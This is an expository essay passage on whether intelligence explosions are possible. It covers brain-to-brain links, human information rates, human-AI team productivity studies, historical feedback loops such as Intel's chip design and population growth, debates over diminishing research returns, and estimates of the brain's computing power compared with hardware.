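1. Each sender looked at one of two flashing lights, one for "rotate" and one for "don't rotate". Electrodes on the scalp picked up which light it was.
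2. A magnetic coil passed on each decision to the receiver, who saw a flash of light for "rotate" and nothing for "don't rotate".
3. The receiver chose by looking at a flashing light as well.
4. The senders saw the result, and the group had a second chance to get it right.

The groups were correct in 81% of trials, or 13 out of 16 on average, compared with 50% for guessing. To see whether receivers would learn whom to trust, the researchers secretly reversed enough of one sender's answers to make 10 of the 16 wrong. Receivers learned to rely on the other sender, but the groups still performed worse than that sender did alone.

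Each sender's decision carried at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no. Receivers often ignored or misread the signals, so the information that passed from the reliable sender to the receiver averaged about a third of a bit. Detecting the decisions took up to ten seconds, and safety rules required an eight-second gap between the two pulses, so the link carried about 0.1 bits per second at best. The three people could have finished much sooner if the senders had spoken their decisions aloud.

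Researchers have made denser links between animals, whose brains they can implant with electrodes. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* describes an experiment in which two monkeys moved a virtual arm together. Adding their brain signals improved control because some of the random noise cancelled out, as it does when people average their estimates. In another version, one monkey controlled the arm's horizontal position and the other its vertical position, and each made fewer errors. The monkeys benefited from pooling signals and dividing work, but these experiments don't show that two brains can have a thought that neither could have had alone.

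### Ten bits per second

Better electrodes could improve on BrainNet, but the brain may limit what people can exchange. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They counted only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

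Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause. In some competitions, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who studied the cube for 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits per second, before making any moves. For comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can pass on more than a billion bits per second.

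| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| BrainNet, two senders together | 0.1 at most |
| Handwriting decoded from a brain implant | 1.5 |
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Listening to a lecture | 13 |
| Reading | 28 to 45 |

Apart from BrainNet's rate, these figures come from Zheng and Meister. They predict that Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink partly to give people a faster connection to computers, would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American, also thinks neural engineering may never get around the limit.

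If the limit holds, a hundred people can together express about 1,000 bits per second, but each of them can follow only one speaker, at about 13 bits per second. Each person therefore misses nearly 99% of what the group could say. Faster cables don't help, because the bottleneck is the listener. At this rate, a person takes in under 6 kilobytes in an hour, less than many networks now carry in a thousandth of a second.

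Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, and designing a better tool is mostly a conscious task.

A more serious problem is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. In the essay *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026), an engineer unconnected with BrainNet, notes that plans or meanings might flow faster inside the brain than anyone can express them. Nobody has measured this. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from faster implants, because people have to form a thought, select it from the alternatives and confirm that they want to send it. More electrodes would do little to speed up those steps.

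Bits are also a poor measure of how useful a message is. "Try it without the oxygen" contains only a few dozen bits, but it might save a chemist a year of work. As Jiang points out, a short sentence can convey a lot between people who share a language, a history and a situation. The low rate therefore doesn't prove that links are useless, but it suggests that shared knowledge, which takes years to acquire, often matters more than a faster channel.

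Finally, two brains with enough direct connections might work as one instead of exchanging messages. Roughly 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a single brain, and people don't experience the traffic between them as conversation. Benson-Tilsen similarly hopes that distant regions of one brain could make use of extra wiring. The 10-bit figure measures the behaviour of a whole person, so it doesn't limit this internal traffic. But a person whose two halves are fully connected still acts at about 10 bits per second. Joining two brains in the same way might therefore replace two slow thinkers with one, who would have to be much cleverer to make up for the loss.

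### Teams of people and AI

An AI assistant avoids some of these limits because it reads much faster than a human colleague and doesn't have to attend meetings. But it still has to work with a person, and researchers have measured the results in two ways. They compare the human-AI team with the person alone to see whether the AI helps, and with whichever of the two does better alone to see whether the combination adds anything.

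In a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results, mostly from before the spread of generative AI, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two working alone. They have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the results automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro et al., 2026), published in October, reports the system's findings from 420 papers on generative AI.

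| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A gain of 0.53 is large for human enhancement. It would put an average person with AI at about the 70th percentile of people without it, well beyond what stimulants or brain training achieve. But on average the human-AI team still did worse than the better of the two alone.

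A simple example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of answers right and a person gets 70%. If the person accepts the AI's answer four times out of five, more or less at random, the team gets 86% right. That is 16 percentage points better than the person alone, but 4 points worse than the AI alone. For the team to beat the AI, the person would have to be good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

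The pattern is not inevitable, as Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 2024 data and found that teams may do better when people learn whether their answers were right and when the AI explains its answers. Neither analysis can establish cause, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis compare the team with its better partner working alone, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

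### Software developers and their assistants

Programming is the closest modern equivalent of Engelbart's experiment, because programmers can use an AI assistant to improve their own tools. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

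That result is now out of date. In a later trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both figures are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them a poor guide to the true benefit, which is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial left out the work on which AI helped most.

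Other methods give much higher figures. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The difference may arise because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as making an unnecessary chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR (2026) also calculated from records of seven staff members' work that an AI coding agent made them 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks where they used it. It treated this range as a loose upper limit on the real benefit.

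When AI helps programmers write code faster, their team doesn't speed up as much, because someone usually has to check the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted through May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains. Suppose a change to a program takes six hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to two hours but doubles the reviewing to four, the total falls only from eight hours to six.

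AI can take over the reviewing too, and better systems will make fewer mistakes for people to find. More of the benefit would then come from the AI itself and less from its link with a person. An engineer who approves almost everything an AI system produces gets much more done, but the pace of further gains depends mainly on how fast the AI improves.

### Which gains lead to further gains?

Many benefits of linking people come only once. Email cut the delivery time of a letter from what might have been two days to about a second, but making it a thousand times faster again would save less than a second on a message that still takes two minutes to read. Similarly, once a network includes nearly every researcher in a field, there are few left to connect. Pooling judgments, choosing more perceptive teammates and sharing out the talking time also bring most of their benefit at the start.

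The gains that do feed back come mainly from software. Programmers can use a better editor, a better way to share code or a better AI assistant to build the next one. A larger community of users also finds more faults and suggests more improvements, which attracts further users. In the growth model, these gains have a θ above zero, meaning that part of each one returns as research labour.

Linking people together speeds up only part of their work, because they still have to read, understand one another and agree on what to build at roughly the speed they always have. They gain more than the pessimistic explanation suggests, but each time the link improves, the work it can't speed up takes a larger share of the remaining time.

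Engelbart's idea would be fairly easy to test again. Several teams could spend a few years improving their own collaboration software, with the same staff and budget throughout, while researchers timed each further 10% rise in a team's productivity. If the intervals stayed equal, r would be about 1 over that period. Intervals that kept getting shorter would be the first good evidence that a group of linked people can set off runaway improvement.

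## Has civilisation been improving itself all along, and why so slowly?

Engelbart's feedback loop eventually worked, but it took half a century and involved millions of people. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that recursive self-improvement happens only collectively. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, an essay in The Newyorker in March 2021, he argued that we know of no IQ at which people become able to raise their own IQ. But people do invent tools for thinking, which others can use to invent better ones. Chiang therefore places self-improvement "at the level of human civilization as a whole". De Vries mostly agrees in *Until Its Time Comes*.

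Decimal numerals, for example, made long calculations much easier, which helped mathematicians compile tables of logarithms that astronomers and engineers used for more than three centuries. Each generation could do sums that the previous one could not, even though learning the numerals gave nobody a better brain.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar observation about individuals in *My Superintelligence Skepticism*. Clever adults typically don't get cleverer with time, even if they spend their careers studying intelligence. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked. The observation is correct, but those researchers had no effective way to alter their brains, so their example is weak evidence about people who do.

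### A chip maker that uses its own chips

The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist, in the form of large groups of people working with computers. His main example is the chip maker Intel, in a passage quoted at length in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel's engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one. Faster chips let them run more detailed simulations and hand more of the design work to software, which helps them make the next chip faster still. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's. In Dvorsky and Naam's debate *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam also noted that corporations work to increase their own abilities but don't seem to have gone through a fast takeoff.

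Company growth is a poor measure of this loop. Sales growth slows once a firm has reached most of its possible customers, even if its products keep improving. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years for decades, including years when Intel grew slowly.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding has a better explanation for why there has been no runaway. Intel contributes only modestly to the world economy and depends on the rest of it for everything it doesn't make itself. He argues that if a million times as many workers suddenly started writing software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. On this view, an intelligence explosion would require explosive growth in the whole economy. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but he thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will do so again.

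Two years before Naam wrote about Intel, Yudkowsky suggested a way to measure the strength of Intel's loop in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Suppose Intel's engineers were given computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could copy the design. If the loop were strong, chips would improve much faster. Yudkowsky guessed that the next doubling would take 17 months instead of 18, and that it would take 19 if the engineers had computers ten years out of date.

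If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers become about 100 times as powerful in ten years. If his guess is right, giving the engineers computers 100 times as powerful speeds up their research by only 6%, and a single doubling speeds it up by less than 1%.

A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a computer from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old computers together and spend more on computing. He didn't work at Intel, and his figures are guesses. But even if the commenter is right, the feedback from better computers to better chips could still be weak. Engineers may need better computers mainly because each new chip is more complicated than the last. In that case, better computers keep progress from slowing down but do little to speed it up.

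For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined the engineers as programs running on the chips they designed. Each doubling would then take half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example, and the runaway would come after three years. The same laboratory's weak loop would become a runaway if its product went from doing a small part of the thinking to doing all of it.

### How population growth sped itself up

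An older feedback loop came closer to an explosion. The economist Michael Kremer studied it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using estimates of world population going back a million years. He based his model on two assumptions.

1. An invention costs the same to create however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves technology at twice the rate.
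2. For most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed. Better technology therefore led to more people, not to richer ones.

Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. If p is population and c is a constant,

dp/dt = cp²

This is the standard growth equation with population in place of ability and an r of 2, so it runs away in finite time.

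Each extra billion people went with a rise of about half a percentage point in the annual growth rate, and population size accounted for a surprisingly high 92% of the variation. The following dates come from interpolating between Kremer's figures.

| World population | Reached in about | Years since last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 500 BC | |
| 200 million | 600 | 1,100 |
| 400 million | 1470 | 870 |
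| 800 million | 1775 | 305 |
| 1.6 billion | 1898 | 123 |
| 3.2 billion | 1963 | 65 |

Doubling times kept getting shorter, as they would in an intelligence explosion, but over thousands of years, so almost nobody alive at the time could have noticed. Between the years 1 and 1600, the population grew by about 0.07% a year, or roughly 2% in a generation.

In 1960 the electrical engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended the curve and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. The pattern began to fail about sixty years earlier. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%, whereas the old relationship implies about 4% for a population of this size.

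Kremer's explanation is that people can multiply only so fast. Eventually technology improved too quickly for the population to keep up, so the average person became richer. Extra income had helped poor families raise more children, but as people became rich they chose to have fewer. People kept inventing, but their inventions no longer led to a matching increase in the number of inventors.

Kremer's estimates also show how much the loop depended on population growth. In the notation of Jones's research model, he obtained a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. The λ is above 1 because it allows for people being more inventive in larger populations, for example through specialisation. Growth accelerated because every gain in technology led to more people. With the same research process but a fixed population, r would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and growth would slow down.

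The long-run correlation doesn't prove that larger populations caused faster progress, so Kremer looked for a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and almost completely separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them, and their technology did rank in order of size. The Old World had the most advanced technology in 1500, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If size had nothing to do with technology, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

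Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size, including in which plants and animals people could domesticate. The model also fits some details poorly, giving the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre in 1500, when the estimate Kremer used was 0.36. The experiment makes it more likely that population helped drive invention, but we can't work out from it how much.

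Kremer's loop is the best evidence that civilisation can improve itself at an accelerating rate. It worked by adding people with ordinary brains, and it slowed when people stopped having as many children as they could feed.

### Do returns always run out?

Caplan's other argument was that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. Hanson, also an economist, largely agreed in *Value Explosions Are Rare*. A company might hope that a new feature will attract customers whose money pays for another feature, which attracts more customers. Hanson wrote that such spirals do occur, but rarely, and that they soon "run out of steam". He advised people to ask for concrete evidence that a case is exceptional when they hear that a small gain will set off an explosion.

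Hanson allowed two large exceptions. One is destruction, since breaking one part can wreck a car. The other is the world as a whole, where improving many small things has usually made it easier to improve them further. He wished he had a better model of why. Part of the reason may be that when one technology stalls, the rest of the economy can keep improving. When steam engines stopped improving much, engineers could work on electric motors instead, but a company that made only steam engines might not survive the change.

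François Chollet also thinks that intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, but he doubts that civilisation's self-improvement speeds up. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that science advances at a roughly constant pace although its resources grow exponentially. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold every 50 years. Yet in his view, physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. Scientists had better tools and far more colleagues, but the remaining discoveries had become proportionally harder.

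He supported this with a simulation of a new scientific field containing 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random value and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers entered the field one at a time with 100 points of effort each and chose the most valuable set of discoveries they could make with that effort. This is the knapsack problem from the stimulant experiment, repeated until the best items are gone. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246.

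The numbers don't fit the exponential decline Chollet described. If each researcher had achieved the same fraction of the previous one's total, the third would have contributed about 120. A more basic problem is that the simulation begins with a fixed stock of discoveries, so returns have to run out. Chollet recognised that new fields add to the stock, as computer science did, but he assumed without data that new fields also get harder to find in the same way.

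### Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet developed the argument in 2017, and Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Chollet claimed that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress, and Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has done so. The example is a good one, though the economy's growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, which lengthened its doubling time from about 14 years to 23.

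Chollet also argued in an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, that improving one part of a system can't improve the whole to the same degree, because another part becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, and that otherwise the economy would have run out of wheat by the year 1200. Both are right about some cases. Farmers found ways to grow more wheat, but nobody has found a way to raise a child to adulthood in a year.

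Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To test this, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might become 50 times faster, and that making the computers 1,000 times faster instead might speed it up at most five times. If those guesses are roughly right, brains limit progress more than computers do, and a civilisation that upgrades only its tools is improving the less important part.

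Yudkowsky added that civilisation is an inefficient way to combine brains. In the chess match "Kasparov versus the World", Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four strong players. Later, the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed human players who had centuries of shared knowledge to draw on. Board games are a favourable example for his argument, however, because a program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

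The two disagree less about human science itself than the tone of the exchange suggests. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that its recent progress has been linear. He mostly blamed bureaucracy, and noted that each new person has to learn everything from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge between brains. He mainly objected to using this record to predict what a different kind of mind could do. Augmented people would still have to spend years learning, unless the augmentation changed how they learned.

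### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

Economists have tried to measure how quickly the returns to research fall. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took roughly 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in farming and medicine. They estimated that research effort across the United States economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

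The eighteenfold rise in chip researchers is surprisingly weak evidence against runaway growth. Growth stays steady only if the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty. In Jones's model, λ times the number of doublings in research effort must then equal β times the number of doublings in technology. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so β was about a fifth of λ.

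Chip design could therefore have led to runaway improvement if θ, the share of each gain that returns as research labour, had been above about 0.2. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implies a θ of about 0.01. If he was right, chip technology failed to explode because faster chips helped so little in designing new ones, even though new ideas were getting harder to find only slowly.

The result is very different for the whole economy. If technology improves by 2% a year, it takes 35 years to double, while research effort has to double every 13 years. That makes β about 2.7 times λ. Runaway growth would then require each 1% improvement in technology to increase the amount of research by more than 2.7%, which is hard to imagine without machines or copied minds doing the research. Kremer's estimates imply a ratio of only 0.5, lower mainly because he counted everyone as a potential inventor, and the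 number of professional researchers has grown much faster than the population.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses falling returns to argue that theories of runaway AI rest on assumptions about growth that lack enough support. According to a *Summary* of the paper, even a slow decline in research productivity matters a great deal when it compounds over many rounds of improvement. If each round takes 5% more work than the last, the fiftieth takes 11 times as much as the first. But if each round also makes the researchers 10% more productive, the fiftieth takes less time than the first. Evidence of falling returns is therefore not enough to rule out runaway AI without evidence of how much each improvement helps the researchers.

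*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort and colleagues, 2025) found that patents per researcher rose at American firms over 46 years. The link between patents and a firm's growth stayed fairly stable, and the slowdown in growth came mostly from changes unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can split one idea across several patents. But the finding weakens the simplest reading of Bloom and colleagues' results, that ideas are getting harder to find, because growth per researcher can fall for other reasons.

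### The choice of scale

Bloom and colleagues' figures also depend on measuring progress in percentages. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the percentage improvement in chip density per researcher fell to about an eighteenth of its former level. But the number of transistors that each researcher's work added to a chip rose more than 100,000-fold, because later doublings started from a much larger number. Economists prefer percentages because a steady percentage rise in productivity gives a steady percentage rise in income. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show that percentages are the right measure of an improvement loop.

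The problem is easier to see in chess, which has an agreed measure of skill. In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind the programs grew exponentially. Felten thought it very plausible that designing machines has similar diminishing returns. If so, a machine that redesigned itself would improve at little more than a constant pace.

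Other fields show a similar pattern. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's argument cites research by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential improvements in hardware led to only linear gains in performance. Naam made the same point about a large class of hard search problems, where exponentially more computing power yields roughly linear progress.

But Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord pointed out, so equal gains in points multiply a player's odds by equal amounts.

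| Lead in Elo points | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

The expected score counts a draw as half a win. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its odds against an opponent who never improves grow tenfold every decade.

Neither scale shows whether a self-improving designer would take off. Suppose a machine's design skill rises by one point whenever its computing power doubles, as Felten found in chess, and that it starts with 2 units of computing power and 1 point of skill. If each point of skill adds one unit of computing power per round, the machine has about 34 units after ten rounds, and its growth is close to linear, as Felten expected. If each point instead adds 50% to its computing power per round, it has about 1.5 million units after ten rounds, and its growth is faster than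 exponential.

The graph of skill against computing power is the same straight line in both worlds. To find out which one we live in, we would have to measure how much sooner a more skilled designer finishes the next design, which chess ratings and IQ scores don't measure.

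## Did a takeoff have to wait for hardware more powerful than a brain?

For most of the history of computing, no hardware came close to the power of a human brain. In his 1993 forecast, Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence from computers less powerful than a brain, and he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than one.

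Vinge's reason was trial and error. Someone who already had the right program could run it on a weak computer, and it would just think slowly. But Vinge expected many false starts, and each attempt has to run before anyone can judge it. Suppose a design needs 20 years of experience, as a person does, before its makers can tell whether it works. Each test would take 20 years on a computer exactly as powerful as a brain, but about a week on one 1,000 times as powerful. Slow testing also holds back human enhancement, but there faster hardware can't make a child grow up sooner.

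Nobody knew how far away hardware more powerful than a brain was. Vinge reported that at a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a Singularity, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

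### Measuring a brain in operations per second

Researchers usually measure computing power in arithmetic operations per second, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's power from the retina, whose job programmers already knew how to imitate. As Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, explained, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

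1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 10¹⁴. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier estimate of 10¹³, based on scaling up by the number of neurons instead.

The method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does, which nobody has shown. It also estimates the computing an efficient program would need to get the same results, not the computing needed to reproduce what neurons do. Moravec's figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

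Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, worked mainly from the brain's parts. Neurons send each other signals across junctions called synapses, so

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 100 |
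| Operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The range is wide because it comes from multiplying three uncertain numbers. Synapses are hard to count because they start to decay soon after death. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of just 1.8 signals per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain consumes, though many earlier writers assumed about 100. The number of operations needed per signal is the least certain. If a signal only nudges the receiving neuron's voltage up or down, one addition is enough. One researcher budgeted 40 operations to model how the effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith allowed 100 to cover anything he had missed.

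Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses a less optimistic estimate of 10²¹ by Tim Dettmers, who concluded that the necessary hardware was out of reach for the century.

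Much of this disagreement is about which details of the brain matter. A computer that only has to do what the brain does can leave out most of the brain's chemistry, but a copy of a particular person's brain may need to include more of it. Carlsmith cites estimates for emulating a brain that range from 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³, for one that follows single molecules.

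### When did machines pass these figures?

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's most powerful supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how fast they solve a large set of equations. Its lists show when the largest machine passed each estimate of the brain's computing power. The prices of single chips show when an ordinary research group could afford the same power, which was later.

The last column of the table covers the whole world. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in use are equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s (reported in 翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so all the chips together can perform about 1.5 × 10²² per second.

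| Operations per second to match a brain | Largest supercomputer | Single chip or graphics card | Brains' worth of AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2002 | 2017, about $700 | 1.5 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 2005 | 2020, about $10,000; 2022, about $1,600 | 150 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2022, about $30,000 | 15 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 2018 | None; about 100 H100s, for $3 million | 150,000 |
| 10²¹ | Not yet | None; about a million H100s | 15 |

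Hardware as powerful as a brain therefore arrived in 2002, arrived in 2022 or is still to come, depending on the estimate and the machine. Even with Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, the first supercomputer to reach it came 17 years before the first card that a student might buy. Vinge's condition that hardware be "substantially" more powerful than a brain makes the date later still. If that means 100 times as powerful, the date for the largest supercomputer moves from 2005 to about 2012 on Moravec's figure, and from 2008 to 2018 on Carlsmith's middle one.

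The most pessimistic estimate has turned out to be a poor forecast. A million H100s could supply 10²¹ operations per second, and the world has at least 15 times that many, although they are scattered among data centres. No supercomputer on the TOP500 list comes close. China's LineShine reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸, and *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it kept first place in November. But Shilov (2026) points out in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that the list increasingly leaves out the largest machines, because AI data centres now absorb so much of the new hardware.

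### Energy, memory and training

A brain-like computer needs power as well as speed. The brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 uses up to 700, as much as 35 brains, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour that costs less than $2 a day. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it is far more energy-efficient than the largest machines. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, enough to power about 2 million brains, but it would do the work of only about 2,200. Electricity is therefore a minor concern for someone who wants one artificial mind but a major one for someone who wants billions.

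Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. The largest memory on a single AI chip in 2025 was 288 gigabytes, so storing that much would take about 350 chips. The computer also has to read the data quickly. According to a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a popular $1,600 graphics card can read about a trillion bytes per second, so reading all the synapses once a second would take 100 cards, even though one card can do the arithmetic. Those 100 cards would have cost $160,000 in 2022. Leading AI models with published sizes have avoided the problem by being smaller. Many have around a trillion adjustable numbers, about one for every hundred synapses in the brain.

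Training raises the requirement much further. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and several later models have needed more than 10²⁶. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second completes only about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. At their TOP500 test speeds, these supercomputers would have taken the following times to train GPT-4.

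| Supercomputer | Year | Time to train GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L | 2005 | 4,600 years |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 620 years |
| Summit | 2018 | 5 years |
| LineShine | 2026 | 3.5 months |

AI developers use less precise arithmetic than the TOP500 test, which would shorten some of these times, especially for the newer machines. The comparison still supports Vinge's reasoning. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, Roadrunner was the first computer to match a brain, yet it would have taken six centuries to complete one training run. Finishing in three months would require a computer about 2,500 times as powerful as a brain, even with no failed runs.

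### Does this explain slow human enhancement?

The late arrival of powerful hardware is a good explanation for why machine intelligence came late. It is much less clear why a takeoff through human augmentation or networked thinking should have had to wait for hardware more powerful than a brain, since people already have brains.

Tools outside the body can help long before they rival a brain, because a tool only has to be better than a person at one useful task. A pocket calculator has less than a billionth of the brain's computing power by any of these estimates, yet it does arithmetic far better than its owner. Engelbart's team edited text and linked documents on a computer far weaker than modern ones.

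A stronger version of the explanation focuses on the tasks that tools leave to people, which limit how much even an infinitely fast computer can speed up a project. These may include choosing which problem to work on and noticing when a result makes no sense. If only a machine with roughly a brain's computing power can do these tasks, weaker tools could never have closed the improvement loop, and θ, the share of each gain that returns as research labour, would have stayed small until recently.

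This version is plausible, but it explains the absence of a machine takeoff better than the absence of a human one. Once a machine can do those tasks too, it removes the human bottleneck by replacing the brain rather than improving it, so the research no longer depends on an augmented person.

The hardware explanation hardly applies to changes inside the body. Vinge described four routes to the Singularity and exempted the biological one from the need for better hardware. Results since then support this. The top supercomputer became about 37 million times as fast between June 1993 and 2026, while stimulants and memory training still produce small gains or none. Cheap computing did help geneticists read DNA and calculate polygenic scores, but children still take as long to grow up. Implants are limited by the number of electrodes that surgeons can place without killing neurons, and connecting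 them to a faster computer doesn't raise that number.

### The exception: emulated people

Whole brain emulation is different because the enhanced person would run on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both have to produce the same outputs as the original, but an emulation also has to produce them by the same internal causes. An AI model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.

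An emulation requires measurements of the brain's structure and activity, a model that turns the measurements into working neurons, and a computer to run it. Scientists are much closer to having the computer than the measurements or the model.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All, in about ten individuals | About half the neurons |
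| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1% of the neurons |
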